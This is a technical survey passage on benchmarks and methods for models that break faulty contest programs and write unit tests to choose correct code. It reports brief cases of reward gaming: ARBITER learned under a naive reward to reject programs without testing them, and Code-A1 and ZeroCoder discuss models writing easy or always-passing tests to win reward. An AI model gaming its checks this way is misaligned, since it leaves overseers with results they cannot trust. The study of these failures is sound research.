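The researchers started with 647 problems from contests held between January 2024 and January 2025. They dropped 152 that involved interaction with a grader or allowed more than one correct output. They also dropped 92 easy ones, because wrong solutions to easy problems tend to contain trivial mistakes.

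For each of the remaining 403 problems, they chose a submission that had given a wrong answer, not one that had crashed or run too slowly. They first looked for a program that had passed all the problem-setters' tests and failed only when another contestant found a counterexample. If there was none, they favored programs that had passed many tests before failing, with a small bonus for those by highly rated contestants.

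The researchers also discarded 58 programs as too easy to break because they failed within a minute on random inputs. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking wrote the generator for these inputs using only the problem statement. An expert removed 21 more programs in which programmers had deliberately planted a bug that only one unlikely number would trigger. The median program in the final set had passed 17 tests before it failed.

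Sinha and colleagues told five models that the program was buggy and asked for a script that prints a failing input. Some prompts added three worked examples, and others added a correct solution. In another condition, the model worked as an agent that could run any code up to ten times before answering and resubmit up to five times if its input was invalid. The table shows the percentage of the 324 programs for which each model found a failing input, next to an estimate of the percentage of problems it could solve.

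| Model | Solved (estimate) | Broken: plain prompt | Broken: worked examples | Broken: correct solution shown | Broken: agent (better of two versions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | 48.7 | 8.6 | 8.9 | 9.3 | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.0 | 5.8 | 5.2 | 4.6 | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.8 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.6 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | not given | 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

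OpenAI's o3-mini found failing inputs for about 9% of the wrong programs at best, although, judging by its rating, it could solve nearly half the problems. Running code helped the models write valid inputs but let them break few additional programs. DeepSeek-R1, for example, produced 45 invalid inputs with the plain prompt and none as an agent. Sinha and colleagues conclude that finding an input that breaks a subtly wrong solution can be harder for a model than solving the problem.

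### Is breaking a program harder than writing one?

Sinha and colleagues calculated the 48.7% from o3-mini's reported Codeforces rating and the problems' difficulty ratings. The formula gives a model a 50% chance of solving a problem with the same rating as the model, and a higher chance on easier problems. Because the figure is not a pass@1 measured on these problems, the real share could be higher or lower.

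The choice of programs also made breaking harder without making the problems harder to solve, because it excluded 58 programs that random inputs had already broken. Even on the generous assumption that o3-mini would have broken all 58, its plain-prompt score would rise from 28 of 324 to 86 of 382, or 23%, which is still less than half the estimated solve rate.

The preference for programs that had passed the official tests has little effect on o3-mini's score. Xu and colleagues counted only 42 such programs in REFUTE. They seem harder to break, since the two best models broke about 4% of such programs across all methods. But even if o3-mini had broken none of the 42, leaving them out would raise its score only to 10%.

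The best evidence for the researchers' conclusion is that showing the models a correct solution barely helped. With the solution, o3-mini found failing inputs for two more programs, while DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse. If the models had failed mainly because they didn't know how to solve the problems, seeing a solution should have helped much more.

However, the models in that condition could read the solution but not run it. In another condition, the model wrote a random input generator, and a computer ran the faulty and correct programs on those inputs until their outputs differed or time ran out. DeepSeek-V3 broke 15.1% of the programs this way, compared with 3.7% when it only read the solution. It could supposedly solve only 10.8% of the problems. DeepSeek-R1 broke 9.9% with the same method, and the paper gives no figure for o3-mini.

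When the models had to write their own slow but simple solution for the comparison, the benefit mostly disappeared. About 35% of the searches ended in a false counterexample, usually because the model's simple solution was wrong.

REFUTE shows that leading models in early 2025 were bad at finding inputs that expose subtle bugs, and that giving them a correct solution helped little. It does not reliably measure the gap between their ability to find such inputs and their ability to write correct programs, because that requires a solve rate measured on the same problems.

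Xu and colleagues came closer to this in June 2026 with UOJ-Bench, the source of the 1,046 faulty programs that Deng's team later used. They had models write solutions to 672 problems. In a separate task, they told the models that each program was buggy and asked for an input that would make it fail. With one attempt at each task, Gemini 3 Pro solved 38.8% of the problems and found a failing input for 44.2% of the programs. It also found one for 61.4% of 479 easier programs, which the standard tests had caught.

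The problems used to test writing do not exactly match those behind the programs used to test breaking, because some problems contributed up to ten faulty programs and others none. But the paper reports that Gemini 3 Pro broke 59.7% of the programs whose problems it had solved and 29.7% of the rest. Since it broke 44% of the programs overall, this implies that it had solved the problems behind about 48% of them. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, the same calculation gives 19% solved and 20% broken. The two skills are about equal on this benchmark, unlike the fivefold gap in REFUTE.

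### Why knowing the right answer is not enough

A correct solution gives the right output for any input, but it doesn't identify the inputs that expose a bug. If a faulty program differs from the correct one on only one in a million inputs, comparing the two on a thousand random inputs has about a 0.1% chance of revealing the bug. To do better, a model has to work backward from a suspicious line to a valid input that makes the line produce an error, and that error must still affect the final output.

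One of the UOJ programs shows how rare such an input can be. The task involves a graph, and all arithmetic is modulo 998,244,353. To save time, the program merges many edges into one and stores two running totals. It later divides the first by the second without checking whether the second has become zero. If that total behaved like a random number, each division would have about a one-in-a-billion chance of failing.

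An attacker must design a graph whose merged edges add up to exactly zero in this arithmetic. Gemini 3 Pro failed to do so in 100 independent attempts. Someone writing a correct solution only has to handle zero properly or avoid the division, and can do either without constructing such a graph.

A model can fix a bug without being able to trigger it. Xu and colleagues tested both repairing and breaking on 216 of the UOJ programs. Gemini 3 Pro repaired 42 programs that it could not break, and broke 37 that it could not repair. They suggest that some repairs come from recognizing a familiar mistake. In C++, `(a-b)%m` can be negative when `a` is smaller than `b`, so programmers often write `(a-b+m)%m` instead. A model can make that change without working out which input would make `a` smaller than `b` at that line.

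Breaking a program does have a practical advantage, because a site with a validator and a reference solution can automatically check every attempt, discard the failures and keep the one that works. Given 100 attempts at each program, Gemini 3 Pro broke 93 of 100 programs sampled from the harder UOJ set. Feedback on each failure helped little, at least for GPT-OSS-120B, which did about as well over ten rounds with independent attempts.

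### Writing and breaking as problems get harder

The UOJ results also show how each skill changes with problem difficulty. The table gives the percentage of single attempts that succeeded in June 2026, with breaking measured on the harder set of programs.

| Model | Task | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Writing | 88.9 | 76.8 | 51.3 | 27.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | Breaking | 87.9 | 75.7 | 56.1 | 51.0 |
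| Gemini 3 Pro | Writing | 94.4 | 80.0 | 46.9 | 18.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Breaking | 87.9 | 63.3 | 45.2 | 31.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Writing | 77.8 | 40.0 | 11.5 | 1.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Breaking | 57.6 | 35.7 | 18.5 | 11.9 |

On easy problems, all three models write correct programs more often than they find inputs that break faulty ones, by margins that range from slight to large. On the hardest problems, they break faulty programs more often than they write correct ones. A likely reason is that someone who nearly solved a very hard problem has already done the difficult part. The remaining bug may be an ordinary mistake, such as an array that is too small, which a model can exploit without being able to devise the algorithm.

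The writing scores may even overstate how well models write correct programs. Models solved fewer recent problems than older ones of similar difficulty, which suggests that they remembered some older solutions. Their success at finding inputs that make wrong programs fail stayed stable over time.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues had found a related pattern in *Coding Triangle* (July 2025) with older models, including DeepSeek-V3 and QwQ-32B. They used 200 problems from AtCoder, a Japanese contest site that labels problems from A (easiest) to F. Each model read the problem statement and wrote code that produced 50 varied inputs, without targeting a particular program. The official solution supplied the outputs. The model got credit for a problem only if its inputs exposed every wrong human submission in the collection.

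The models solved a smaller share of problems as difficulty rose. Their score for inputs dropped on the medium-difficulty problems, C and D, but recovered on E and F, where it sometimes exceeded the share of problems solved. Zhang and colleagues explain that medium-difficulty problems have many special cases, while the hardest ones depend mainly on choosing the right algorithm. A program built on the wrong algorithm probably fails on many inputs, so even a fairly simple test set can catch it.

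Showing the model a correct program clearly improved the inputs it generated, especially on E and F. A human-written explanation of the solution did not, perhaps because it leaves out the code details where special cases arise. The benefit of a correct program seems to contradict REFUTE, but the two tasks differ. Zhang's models had to expose ordinary wrong submissions, many of which fail on any reasonably thorough set of inputs, whereas Sinha and colleagues had removed programs that a blind generator could break.

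Despite these differences between problems, the models in UOJ-Bench that were better at writing correct programs were almost always better at finding inputs that make wrong ones fail. A model was also more likely to break a program if that model had solved the problem itself.

### CodeHacker: an agent for breaking programs

In February 2026, Shi and colleagues built an agent that follows the routine of a contestant trying to break a rival's program. Its targets were incorrect programs that had passed the tests in a public dataset but failed the stricter official ones.

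The agent first repairs the tools that will judge its inputs. It looks for illegal inputs that the validator accepts and legal ones that it rejects, and rewrites the validator if it finds either. It tests and repairs the checker the same way, using wrong answers that look right and right answers that look unusual. Human experts had to step in for fewer than 5% of cases, mostly on difficult problems.

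The agent then studies the target. It can run the program on small inputs to test a suspicion, and use Python to calculate, for instance, whether a number will overflow. Three generators turn the results into attacks:

- One produces very large or oddly structured inputs.
- One asks the language model for an input aimed at the suspected bug.
- One attacks programs that use hashing, which replaces a long string with a short number, by constructing two different strings with the same number.

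If an attack fails, the agent revises it, for up to five rounds. After each round, the judge reports whether the target has failed. The models in REFUTE received no such feedback before their final answer.

Shi and colleagues also measured how often some of the models wrote correct programs for problems from the same source, using their strengthened tests.

| Model | Problems solved | Programs broken |
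|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81.6% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 76.7% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.5% | 35.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning off | 59.7% | 23.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 47.5% | 10.0% |

All five models wrote correct programs more often than they found inputs that made faulty ones fail, even though they had several rounds to find an input and only one attempt to write a program. An unknown part of this gap comes from the choice of faulty programs, which had all passed a set of tests already. The ranking of the models is more informative than the gap. GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 3 Flash were almost equal at writing programs, but GPT-5-Mini found failing inputs for far more of the faulty ones. Turning off DeepSeek's reasoning lowered its success rate by 22 percentage points at writing programs and 41 at finding failing inputs.

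The agent's specialized components affected its success rate less than the choice of model did. With GPT-5-Mini, removing the rounds of revision lowered the success rate from 51.4% to 46.6%, and removing the study of the target lowered it to 49.9%. The attack on hashing applied to only about 0.4% of the programs, but it broke all of those.

### Newer models and training on counterexamples

The strongest models of October 2026 do much better. In Deng's tests, GPT-5.5 broke 77.0% of the harder UOJ programs in one attempt without running any code, and Claude Opus 4.8 broke 67.1%. On faulty programs from the harder divisions of the USA Computing Olympiad, they broke 92.0% and 87.6% respectively. REFUTE used different programs, so the rise from 9% does not measure progress precisely. But every harder UOJ program had passed the site's standard tests, and REFUTE's best models did especially badly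 on programs that had passed such tests.

Deng's models also had a harder task in one respect, because nobody told them that the programs were wrong. They had to judge a program incorrect before submitting an input to make it fail. About three quarters of Opus's misses on the harder UOJ set were programs it had accepted as correct, whereas REFUTE's models failed to trigger bugs they had been told existed. When Opus did submit a legal input, the program failed 90% of the time, though Opus may have rejected some programs only because it had already found a failing input.

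Smaller models gained a lot from being able to run code. Across both benchmarks, Qwen3.6-35B found failing inputs for 16.1% of the faulty programs without tools and 40.6% with them. Deng and colleagues then trained it with reinforcement learning to produce ARBITER, which found failing inputs for 62.7%.

When the model was rewarded only for correct verdicts, it learned to reject programs without testing them, because 85% of the training programs were wrong. Its use of tools fell from about five calls per program to less than one. The reward was therefore changed to 0.05 points for correctly rejecting a program and 0.75 for finding an input that made it fail, with small amounts for intermediate steps such as producing a legal input.

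Critics trained on test results learn to accept any bug that the tests miss. This reward also reduces that problem, because ARBITER earns a bonus for finding a valid counterexample to a program that passed the official tests. Xu and colleagues showed in June 2026 that such bugs are not especially rare. They gave GPT-OSS-120B ten attempts at each of 4,854 randomly chosen UOJ programs that had passed every known test, and it made 200 of them fail.

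## Checking programs with unit tests written by a model

The benchmarks for counterexamples get the right output from a reference solution. A developer who asks a model for a new program usually has no such solution. The common workaround is to have the model write several programs and several unit tests, run every program on every test, and keep the program that does best. The model writes the expected outputs as well as the inputs, so any test may be wrong, and running it doesn't reveal whether it is. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (Chu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 178 publications and lists the correctness of expected outputs as an open problem.

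### The pass matrix

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, use this procedure in CURE, a method for training one model to write both programs and tests. The model writes $n$ programs and $m$ tests for a problem. The results fill an $n \times m$ table, which Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACES*, call the pass matrix. The entry $B_{j,l}$ is 1 if program $j$ passes test $l$ and 0 if it fails. A program's score is the number of tests it passes:

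$$R_j = \sum_{l=1}^{m} B_{j,l}.$$

The program with the highest score is chosen. Suppose a model attempts the bracket problem three times, writing the correct running-depth program, the faulty counting program, and a program that accepts only repeated pairs such as `<><>` and so wrongly rejects nested brackets. It also writes four tests, the last with the wrong expected output.

| Program | `<<>>` → True | `><` → False | `<>><` → False | `><<>` → True (wrong) | Score |
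|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running depth (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Counting | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Repeated pairs | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The correct program wins even though it fails the incorrect test. The counting program passes that test because it makes the same mistake, but it fails two correct tests. If the model had also expected True for `<>><`, the counting program would have won three points to two.

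### How many wrong tests the method can tolerate

Wang and colleagues work out when counting passes favors a correct program over a wrong one. They assume that a correct program passes every correct test and fails every wrong one. Let $p_u$ be the chance that a test is correct, $p_{01}$ the chance that the wrong program passes a correct test, and $p_{00}$ the chance that it passes a wrong test. The correct program gains a point on its rival when the rival fails a correct test, and loses one when the rival passes a wrong test. Its average lead per test is therefore

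$$\mu = p_u(1-p_{01}) - (1-p_u)\,p_{00}.$$

In the table, three quarters of the tests are correct. The counting program fails two of those three and passes the wrong test, so $\mu = 0.75 \times \tfrac{2}{3} - 0.25 \times 1 = 0.25$, or one point over four tests. With the second mistaken test, $\mu$ falls to −0.25.

If $\mu$ is positive, the chance that the correct program outscores the wrong one approaches 1 as the number of tests $m$ grows, and is at least about $1 - e^{-\mu^2 m/8}$. This bound is loose. At $\mu = 0.25$, it guarantees a 79% chance only after 200 tests. If $\mu$ is negative, more tests make the wrong choice more likely.

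Wrong tests usually do little harm because a wrong program rarely gives the wrong output that the test expects. Wang and colleagues warn that this protection can fail when tests are very inaccurate, when the problem is ambiguous, or when there are only two possible answers, as with brackets. Their proof treats the tests as independent, so it doesn't cover a model that misreads the problem the same way in most of its tests.

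### CodeT: scoring by agreement

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, introduced a scoring rule that also considers how many programs agree. The researchers, at Microsoft, used OpenAI's early Codex models to write 100 programs and up to 500 tests for each HumanEval problem. CodeT puts programs that pass exactly the same tests into one group. If $S_x$ is the group of programs and $S_y$ the set of tests they pass, the group's score is

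$$f(S) = |S_x|\,|S_y|.$$

CodeT then submits any program from the highest-scoring group. Two programs that pass the same three tests score 6, so they beat a single program that passes four tests. The method relies on correct programs all behaving alike and wrong programs seldom agreeing by chance, since they fail in different ways.

In one HumanEval problem, the program must check whether every number in a list is below a threshold. Thirty of the programs wrongly accepted numbers equal to the threshold but passed 226 generated tests, while 61 correct programs passed only 218. Ranking by tests passed alone would have put the incorrect group first. CodeT multiplies the number of programs in a group by the number of tests they pass, so it ranked the correct group higher, with a score of 13,298 against 6,780.

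The rule can fail when many programs share the same mistake. In another problem, the task was to add the first and last values of a list, but four programs added all the values. They passed 138 tests and scored 552. Three programs that read the task correctly passed 158 tests but scored 474, so CodeT chose the wrong group. CodeT would also choose wrongly in the bracket example if the model wrote the counting program twice, because two programs passing two tests score 4 and the correct program scores 3.

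CodeT raised the share of problems that the strongest Codex model solved with one submitted program from 47.0% to 65.8% on HumanEval and from 58.1% to 67.7% on MBPP. On CodeContests, where the model wrote 1,000 programs per problem, the share rose only from 0.7% to 2.1%. Better tests also helped weaker models choose among their own programs. InCoder, a small open model, solved 34.4% of the MBPP problems with its own tests and 50.3% with tests from the strongest Codex model.

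Later results don't show that agreement is always better than counting. Sun and colleagues compared several rules on about 200 programs and 500 tests per problem, all written by GPT-3.5. Their method, ACES, gives some tests more weight than others. It sets one test aside, ranks the programs by the remaining tests, and checks whether the programs that pass the set-aside test rank above those that fail it. If they don't, the test probably favors wrong programs and gets little or no weight. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with one submitted program.

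| How the program was chosen | HumanEval | HumanEval with stricter grading | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 68.4 | 58.8 | 66.8 |
| CodeT | 78.0 | 67.9 | 71.9 |
| Most tests passed | 80.5 | 69.5 | 68.6 |
| ACES, fixed formula | 82.9 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
| ACES, optimized weights | 84.1 | 74.4 | 72.4 |

Simple counting beat CodeT on two of the three benchmarks but lost to it on MBPP. The optimized version of ACES did best on all three, but its settings varied by benchmark, so some of its lead may come from tuning. The fixed formula has no settings to tune and still beat simple counting on all three benchmarks. Every method used the same tests, so how the test results are combined matters too.

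### CURE: rewarding tests that separate right from wrong programs

CodeT takes the model's tests as they come, while CURE trains the model to write better ones. Its goal is high *reward precision*, the probability that a correct program passes more of the generated tests than a wrong one does. This measures a whole set of tests, but reinforcement learning needs a reward for each test. Wang and colleagues derive one by estimating $\mu$ for each test:

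1. The model writes 16 programs and 16 tests for a problem. The training data also supplies some tests known to be correct.
2. A program that passes all the known tests counts as correct, and any other program counts as wrong.
3. If every correct program passes a generated test, that test earns one point for each wrong program that fails it.
4. If any correct program fails the generated test, the test loses one point for each wrong program that passes it.

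In the bracket example, each of the three correct tests earns one point because exactly one wrong program fails it. The wrong test loses a point because the counting program passes it. A test that expects True for `<>` earns nothing, since all three programs pass.

A simpler reward would give a test one point whenever all the correct programs pass it. The test on `<>` would then earn as much as the test on `><`, which exposes the counting program. The model is also most likely to predict the right output for easy inputs, so it would learn to write tests that almost any program passes.

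An experiment with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct supports this reasoning. When the model was trained with the simpler reward, wrong programs passed 42.2% of the correct tests and 14.7% of the wrong ones. With CURE's reward, the rates were 36.5% and 9.1%, so $\mu$ is positive if at least 13% of the tests are correct, compared with about 20% under the simpler reward. These rates are averages, however, and a wrong program built on a common misunderstanding could still pass more tests than a correct one on a particular problem.

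CURE also trains the same model to write programs, rewarding each program for the number of known tests it passes. The next table gives percentages for the 14B model before and after training. The last column is the gain in percentage points from using 16 generated tests to choose among 16 programs, compared with submitting one program at random.

| Benchmark | Correct tests | Correct programs (pass@1) | Chosen program correct | Gain from choosing |
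|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 27.8 → 73.3 | 36.4 → 47.5 | 51.7 → 60.2 | 15.3 → 12.7 |
| MBPP | 72.8 → 91.6 | 76.3 → 78.5 | 83.2 → 88.2 | 6.9 → 9.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 35.7 → 81.4 | 33.5 → 40.5 | 45.1 → 50.5 | 11.6 → 10.0 |
| CodeContests | 43.8 → 86.0 | 25.6 → 32.1 | 33.4 → 44.4 | 7.8 → 12.3 |
| Codeforces | 20.7 → 82.3 | 7.3 → 12.1 | 12.5 → 25.9 | 5.2 → 13.8 |

Wang and colleagues argue that writing a test is much easier than solving the problem, because the model can pick an input small enough to work out by hand. One of their examples asks for a way to cut a list into three pieces so that the sum of the pieces' first elements is as small as possible. For the list 2, 3, 4, 1, the trained model tried all three ways to cut it and found the correct answer, 6, without needing an algorithm for long lists.

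The untrained model's results only partly support the argument. It wrote correct tests more often than correct programs on the two sets of contest problems, but less often on LiveBench and MBPP. The reasoning model Qwen3-4B wrote correct programs for 74.5% of LiveCodeBench problems, but only 50.9% of its tests were correct. Writing a test can take less insight than writing a program, but the model has to calculate the test's expected output itself instead of writing code for a computer to do it.

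Training made the tests far more accurate but improved the choice of program much less. On LiveCodeBench, the share of correct tests more than doubled, while the gain from using them to choose a program fell slightly. Test accuracy doesn't measure how many wrong programs a test exposes, and a model that writes better programs may also leave fewer problems where the choice matters. For Qwen3-4B, training raised test accuracy on LiveCodeBench to 86.8%, but the score after choosing rose only from 80.0% to 80.6%.

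The clearest evidence for better tests comes from an experiment in which another model wrote the programs. GPT-4o-mini solved 44.3% of LiveCodeBench problems in one attempt. Using its own tests to choose among 16 attempts raised this to 50.7%, and using tests from the trained 4B model raised it to 56.8%. Averaged over the five benchmarks, accuracy was 5.5 percentage points higher with the 4B model's tests than with GPT-4o-mini's own. When GPT-4.1-mini, which is better at writing programs, replaced GPT-4o-mini, the advantage was only 1.8 points.

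### MIST-RL: rewarding only new faults

CURE rewards each test separately, so ten tests that expose the same bug can all earn the full reward. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) address this repetition in *MIST-RL*. They asked CodeRM-8B, a model trained to write tests, for 20 tests per HumanEval problem. The first five typically achieved over 85% of the whole set's fault detection.

MIST-RL measures fault detection with *mutants*, copies of a program with one small change, such as `<` replaced by `<=`. A test "kills" a mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the mutant. MIST-RL trains CodeRM-8B to write tests one after another and rewards each test only for killing mutants that survived all the earlier tests. Suppose the first test kills mutants 1, 2 and 3. A second test that kills only 2 and 3 incurs a penalty, and a later test that kills 3 and 4 earns credit only for 4. The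 penalty for repetition grows as the list of tests gets longer. A test that fails on the original program incurs a larger penalty and ends the sequence, which discourages wrong expected outputs.

One HumanEval problem is to determine whether rotating a list can sort it. A mutant of the solution skips rotation by one position. CodeRM-8B's tests used longer lists, such as `[3, 4, 5, 1, 2]`, which needed other rotations, so they missed the bug. The trained model tested `[2, 1]`, which only the skipped rotation can sort.

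On HumanEval, the trained model's tests killed 74.0% of the mutants, compared with 45.5% for CodeRM-8B's, with fewer tests per problem (about six versus nearly eight). Without the rule that only new kills count, the rate fell to 65.1%. Without the penalty for repetition, the model wrote about 14 tests per problem.

The better tests helped only a little in choosing programs. Selecting from ten programs by Llama-3-8B with MIST-RL's tests gave a correct program for 48.8% of the 164 problems, compared with 45.7% with CodeRM-8B's tests. That is a difference of five problems, and it shrank to two with 20 programs. Perfect selection would have reached 70.1% with ten programs and 75.0% with 20. Mutants contain small slips in otherwise correct code, while a model's own wrong programs may rest on a misunderstanding of the task, so how well tests kill mutants is probably an imperfect guide to how well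 they catch a model's mistakes.

### Learning from the writer's current mistakes

In *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train the test writer on wrong programs that the same model has recently written. Their method, TCS, first rewards any test that agrees with a reference solution. Once about three quarters of the tests agree, it shows the model a wrong program and rewards only correct tests that make this program fail. Starting with the harder goal didn't work well, because a weak test writer almost never earned a reward.

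The 7B model in this study wrote 32 programs for each LiveCodeBench problem and one test for each program, and every program was run on every test. Using the results to choose a program raised the share of problems solved from 28.6% to 43.0% before training and from 37.0% to 48.8% after training. The gain from choosing shrank here too, but on TACO, a harder set of contest problems, it grew from 4.3 to 11.3 percentage points.

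The researchers also tried a general-purpose reward model, which scores programs by reading them. On TACO, selecting programs with it worked better than using the untrained model's tests (24.9% against 18.7%) but worse than using the trained model's (31.1% against 35.4%). But good human-written tests are hard to replace. Before training, using only the few public tests supplied with each LiveCodeBench problem gave a score of 46.0%, higher than using the model's own 32 tests.

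Most of these methods need correct code or tests during training, but no reference solution afterwards. TCS uses a reference solution, and MIST-RL needs a working function to mutate. CURE needs no reference code, but *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) points out that the known tests CURE uses are still supervision. The method in *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also checks generated tests against a reference solution. It trains separate models to write programs and tests, because a single model that sees its own program could write easy tests to help that program pass.

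*ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains without programs or tests known to be correct. It uses the pass matrix, which records which programs pass which tests, to choose programs to treat as correct, and it rewards tests that those programs pass. A model could earn this reward by writing tests that always pass, so *ZeroCoder* also rewards tests that mutated copies of a chosen program fail. With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, this training improved program writing by 14.5% relative to the untrained model. The improvement rose to 21.6% when ten labeled problems were used to readjust the selection rule during training.

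### What tests require and what they provide

A critic can read a fragment that won't run by itself, as CriticGPT did with code taken from ChatGPT's answers. Unit tests need enough correct expected outputs and a working environment with the right libraries and data, and sometimes a stand-in for an outside service. With several programs, comparing which ones pass which tests can often offset a wrong test, but with only one program, a failure may mean that either the program or the test is wrong.

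Either method can take less compute than the other. A model can write 16 tests once and use them on any number of programs, whereas a critic has to read each program separately. But tests for long problems take a lot of compute to write, so *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) allowed CodeT up to 500 tests per problem on HumanEval and only 100 on LiveCodeBench.

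A failed test gives the developer an input, an expected output and an actual output, so anyone can reproduce the failure. If a test fails because the running-depth program returned False for `><<>` instead of True, the developer can see from the first character, a closing bracket, that the test is wrong. To check a critic's claim that the program mishandles some strings, the developer would have to read the code or find such a string. Once the developer has confirmed the expected output, the test can also run automatically after every later change to the program.

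## How generated tests mislead, and how they compare with critics

A wrong expected output in a generated test can go unnoticed, because most programming problems have answers that take longer to work out than the False for `><<>`. A correct test can also be useless if the faulty program passes it. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measure these failures, and a few also compare generated tests with critics on the same programs.

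### Wrong expected outputs

A unit test can expose a bug only if its input makes the program go wrong and its expected output is right. *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models get each part right. It used 170 wrong programs that small models had written for MBPP+ problems. Each program passed 50–95% of the benchmark's tests. The *attack rate* is the share of generated tests whose input makes the faulty program and the reference solution give different outputs. *Output accuracy* is the share whose expected output matches the reference solution's.

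One example is a function that should return the next palindrome above a given number but works only for multiples of 10. A test that expects 121 for the input 120 is correct but misses the bug, while a test that expects 131 for 123 exposes it. If the model had written a test that expected 141 for 123, the program would probably have failed it, but a developer who trusted the test would have changed the program to return another wrong number.

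The table shows the percentage of tests that met each condition and the percentage that met both.

| Model | How it wrote the tests | Attack rate | Output accuracy | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | From the task alone | 26.3 | 57.3 | 13.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Asked to break the faulty program | 39.8 | 40.8 | 14.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | The same, after training | 42.0 | 58.0 | 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | From the task alone | 25.3 | 47.3 | 11.4 |
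| Qwen2.5 32B | Asked to break the faulty program | 52.0 | 48.4 | 29.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | The same, after training | 56.1 | 59.2 | 34.7 |
| GPT-4o | From the task alone | 23.9 | 57.3 | 17.3 |
| GPT-4o | Asked to break the faulty program | 54.5 | 60.4 | 33.3 |

When the 7B model saw the faulty program and tried to break it, its attack rate rose by 13.5 points but its output accuracy fell by 16.5, so it wrote hardly any more useful tests. Two 8B Llama models showed the same pattern. So did DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, though its output accuracy fell by only 5.5 points while its attack rate more than doubled. Inputs that expose a subtle bug are often edge cases, and the right answer to an edge case is harder to work out. Prasad and colleagues present this trade-off between attack rate and output accuracy as general, but it doesn't appear in the averages for Qwen2.5 32B or GPT-4o. GPT-4o's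 attack rate more than doubled and its output accuracy rose slightly, but only a third of its tests were useful.

The training method, UTGen, starts from correct programs in a public dataset. The model introduces a bug into each program and proposes test inputs. UTGen then runs both versions and keeps the inputs that produce different outputs. The correct program supplies the expected output, and the model writes reasoning that leads to it. Fine-tuning on these examples raised both rates. The trained 32B model wrote useful tests slightly more often than GPT-4o, though about two thirds of its tests still failed to reveal the bug or had the wrong expected output.

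Voting removes some of the remaining errors. The model works out the expected output eight times for the same input, and the system keeps the most common answer only if it wins a majority. Prasad and colleagues tested this on 325 faulty programs, which the 7B model tried to repair with the help of its own tests. It repaired 37.5% of them using UTGen's tests with voting, and 26.2% without voting. The figures were 34.8% and 30.8% using tests that the untrained model had written without seeing the program. UTGen's tests, which are aimed at bugs, were therefore less helpful than the untrained model's tests when there was no voting. The researchers' explanation is that tests aimed at bugs use harder inputs, and the model needs several tries to settle on the right output for these.

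### Tests that accept wrong programs and reject right ones

A set of tests can be too weak even when every expected output is right. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which a program must add up the distances from every node of a tree to its root. A naive program walks from each node to the root separately. Paths in a random tree are short, so this program is usually fast enough to pass tests that use random trees. It is far too slow on a large tree that forms a single chain, but a tester has to think of that shape, and a language model can't easily write out such a large input directly.

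HardTestGen has GPT-4o write programs that generate test inputs. Some inputs are random within the problem's limits, some lead to each kind of answer (such as "yes" and "no"), and some are meant to make flawed solutions proposed by GPT-4o fail. The expected outputs come from correct programs written by people, and the method keeps them only if two of these programs agree on more than 90% of the inputs.

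He and colleagues compared these tests with those in two existing datasets, CodeContests and TACO. They had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B write ten programs for each of 1,253 contest problems and used the contest sites' own tests to determine which were correct. They measure precision and recall at finding correct programs rather than bugs, so the table describes both measures in words. The first and third percentage columns are averages over four difficulty levels.

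| Tests | Accepted programs that are correct | The same, hardest problems | Correct programs that the tests accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 51.6 | 10.8 | 86.0 |
| TACO | 61.0 | 17.8 | 79.0 |
| HardTestGen, only inputs GPT-4o wrote directly | 42.4 | 8.0 | 92.3 |
| HardTestGen, all inputs | 79.2 | 55.9 | 91.7 |

On the hardest problems, about nine in ten of the programs that passed the CodeContests tests were wrong. TACO's tests also rejected about a fifth of the correct programs. When GPT-4o wrote the test inputs directly, nearly every correct program passed, but so many wrong ones also passed that on the hardest problems only 8% of the passing programs were correct.

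These percentages, like a critic's precision, also depend on which model wrote the programs. On the hardest problems, 63.3% of GPT-4o's programs that passed TACO's tests were correct, compared with 17.8% of the 7B model's. A better model submits fewer wrong programs, and its errors may also be easier for small tests to catch. Small tests are more likely to miss programs that work but are too slow, which He and colleagues think weaker models produce more often.

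The researchers also trained Qwen3-4B in two runs on the same 5,000 or so problems, using HardTestGen's tests as the reward in one and TACO's in the other. Its pass@1 on 105 LiveCodeBench problems went from 38.5% to 39.4% with HardTestGen's tests and down to 37.0% with TACO's, differences that amount to one or two problems. The share of problems solved at least once in ten attempts rose from 56.2% to 64.8% with HardTestGen's tests and to 57.1% with TACO's.

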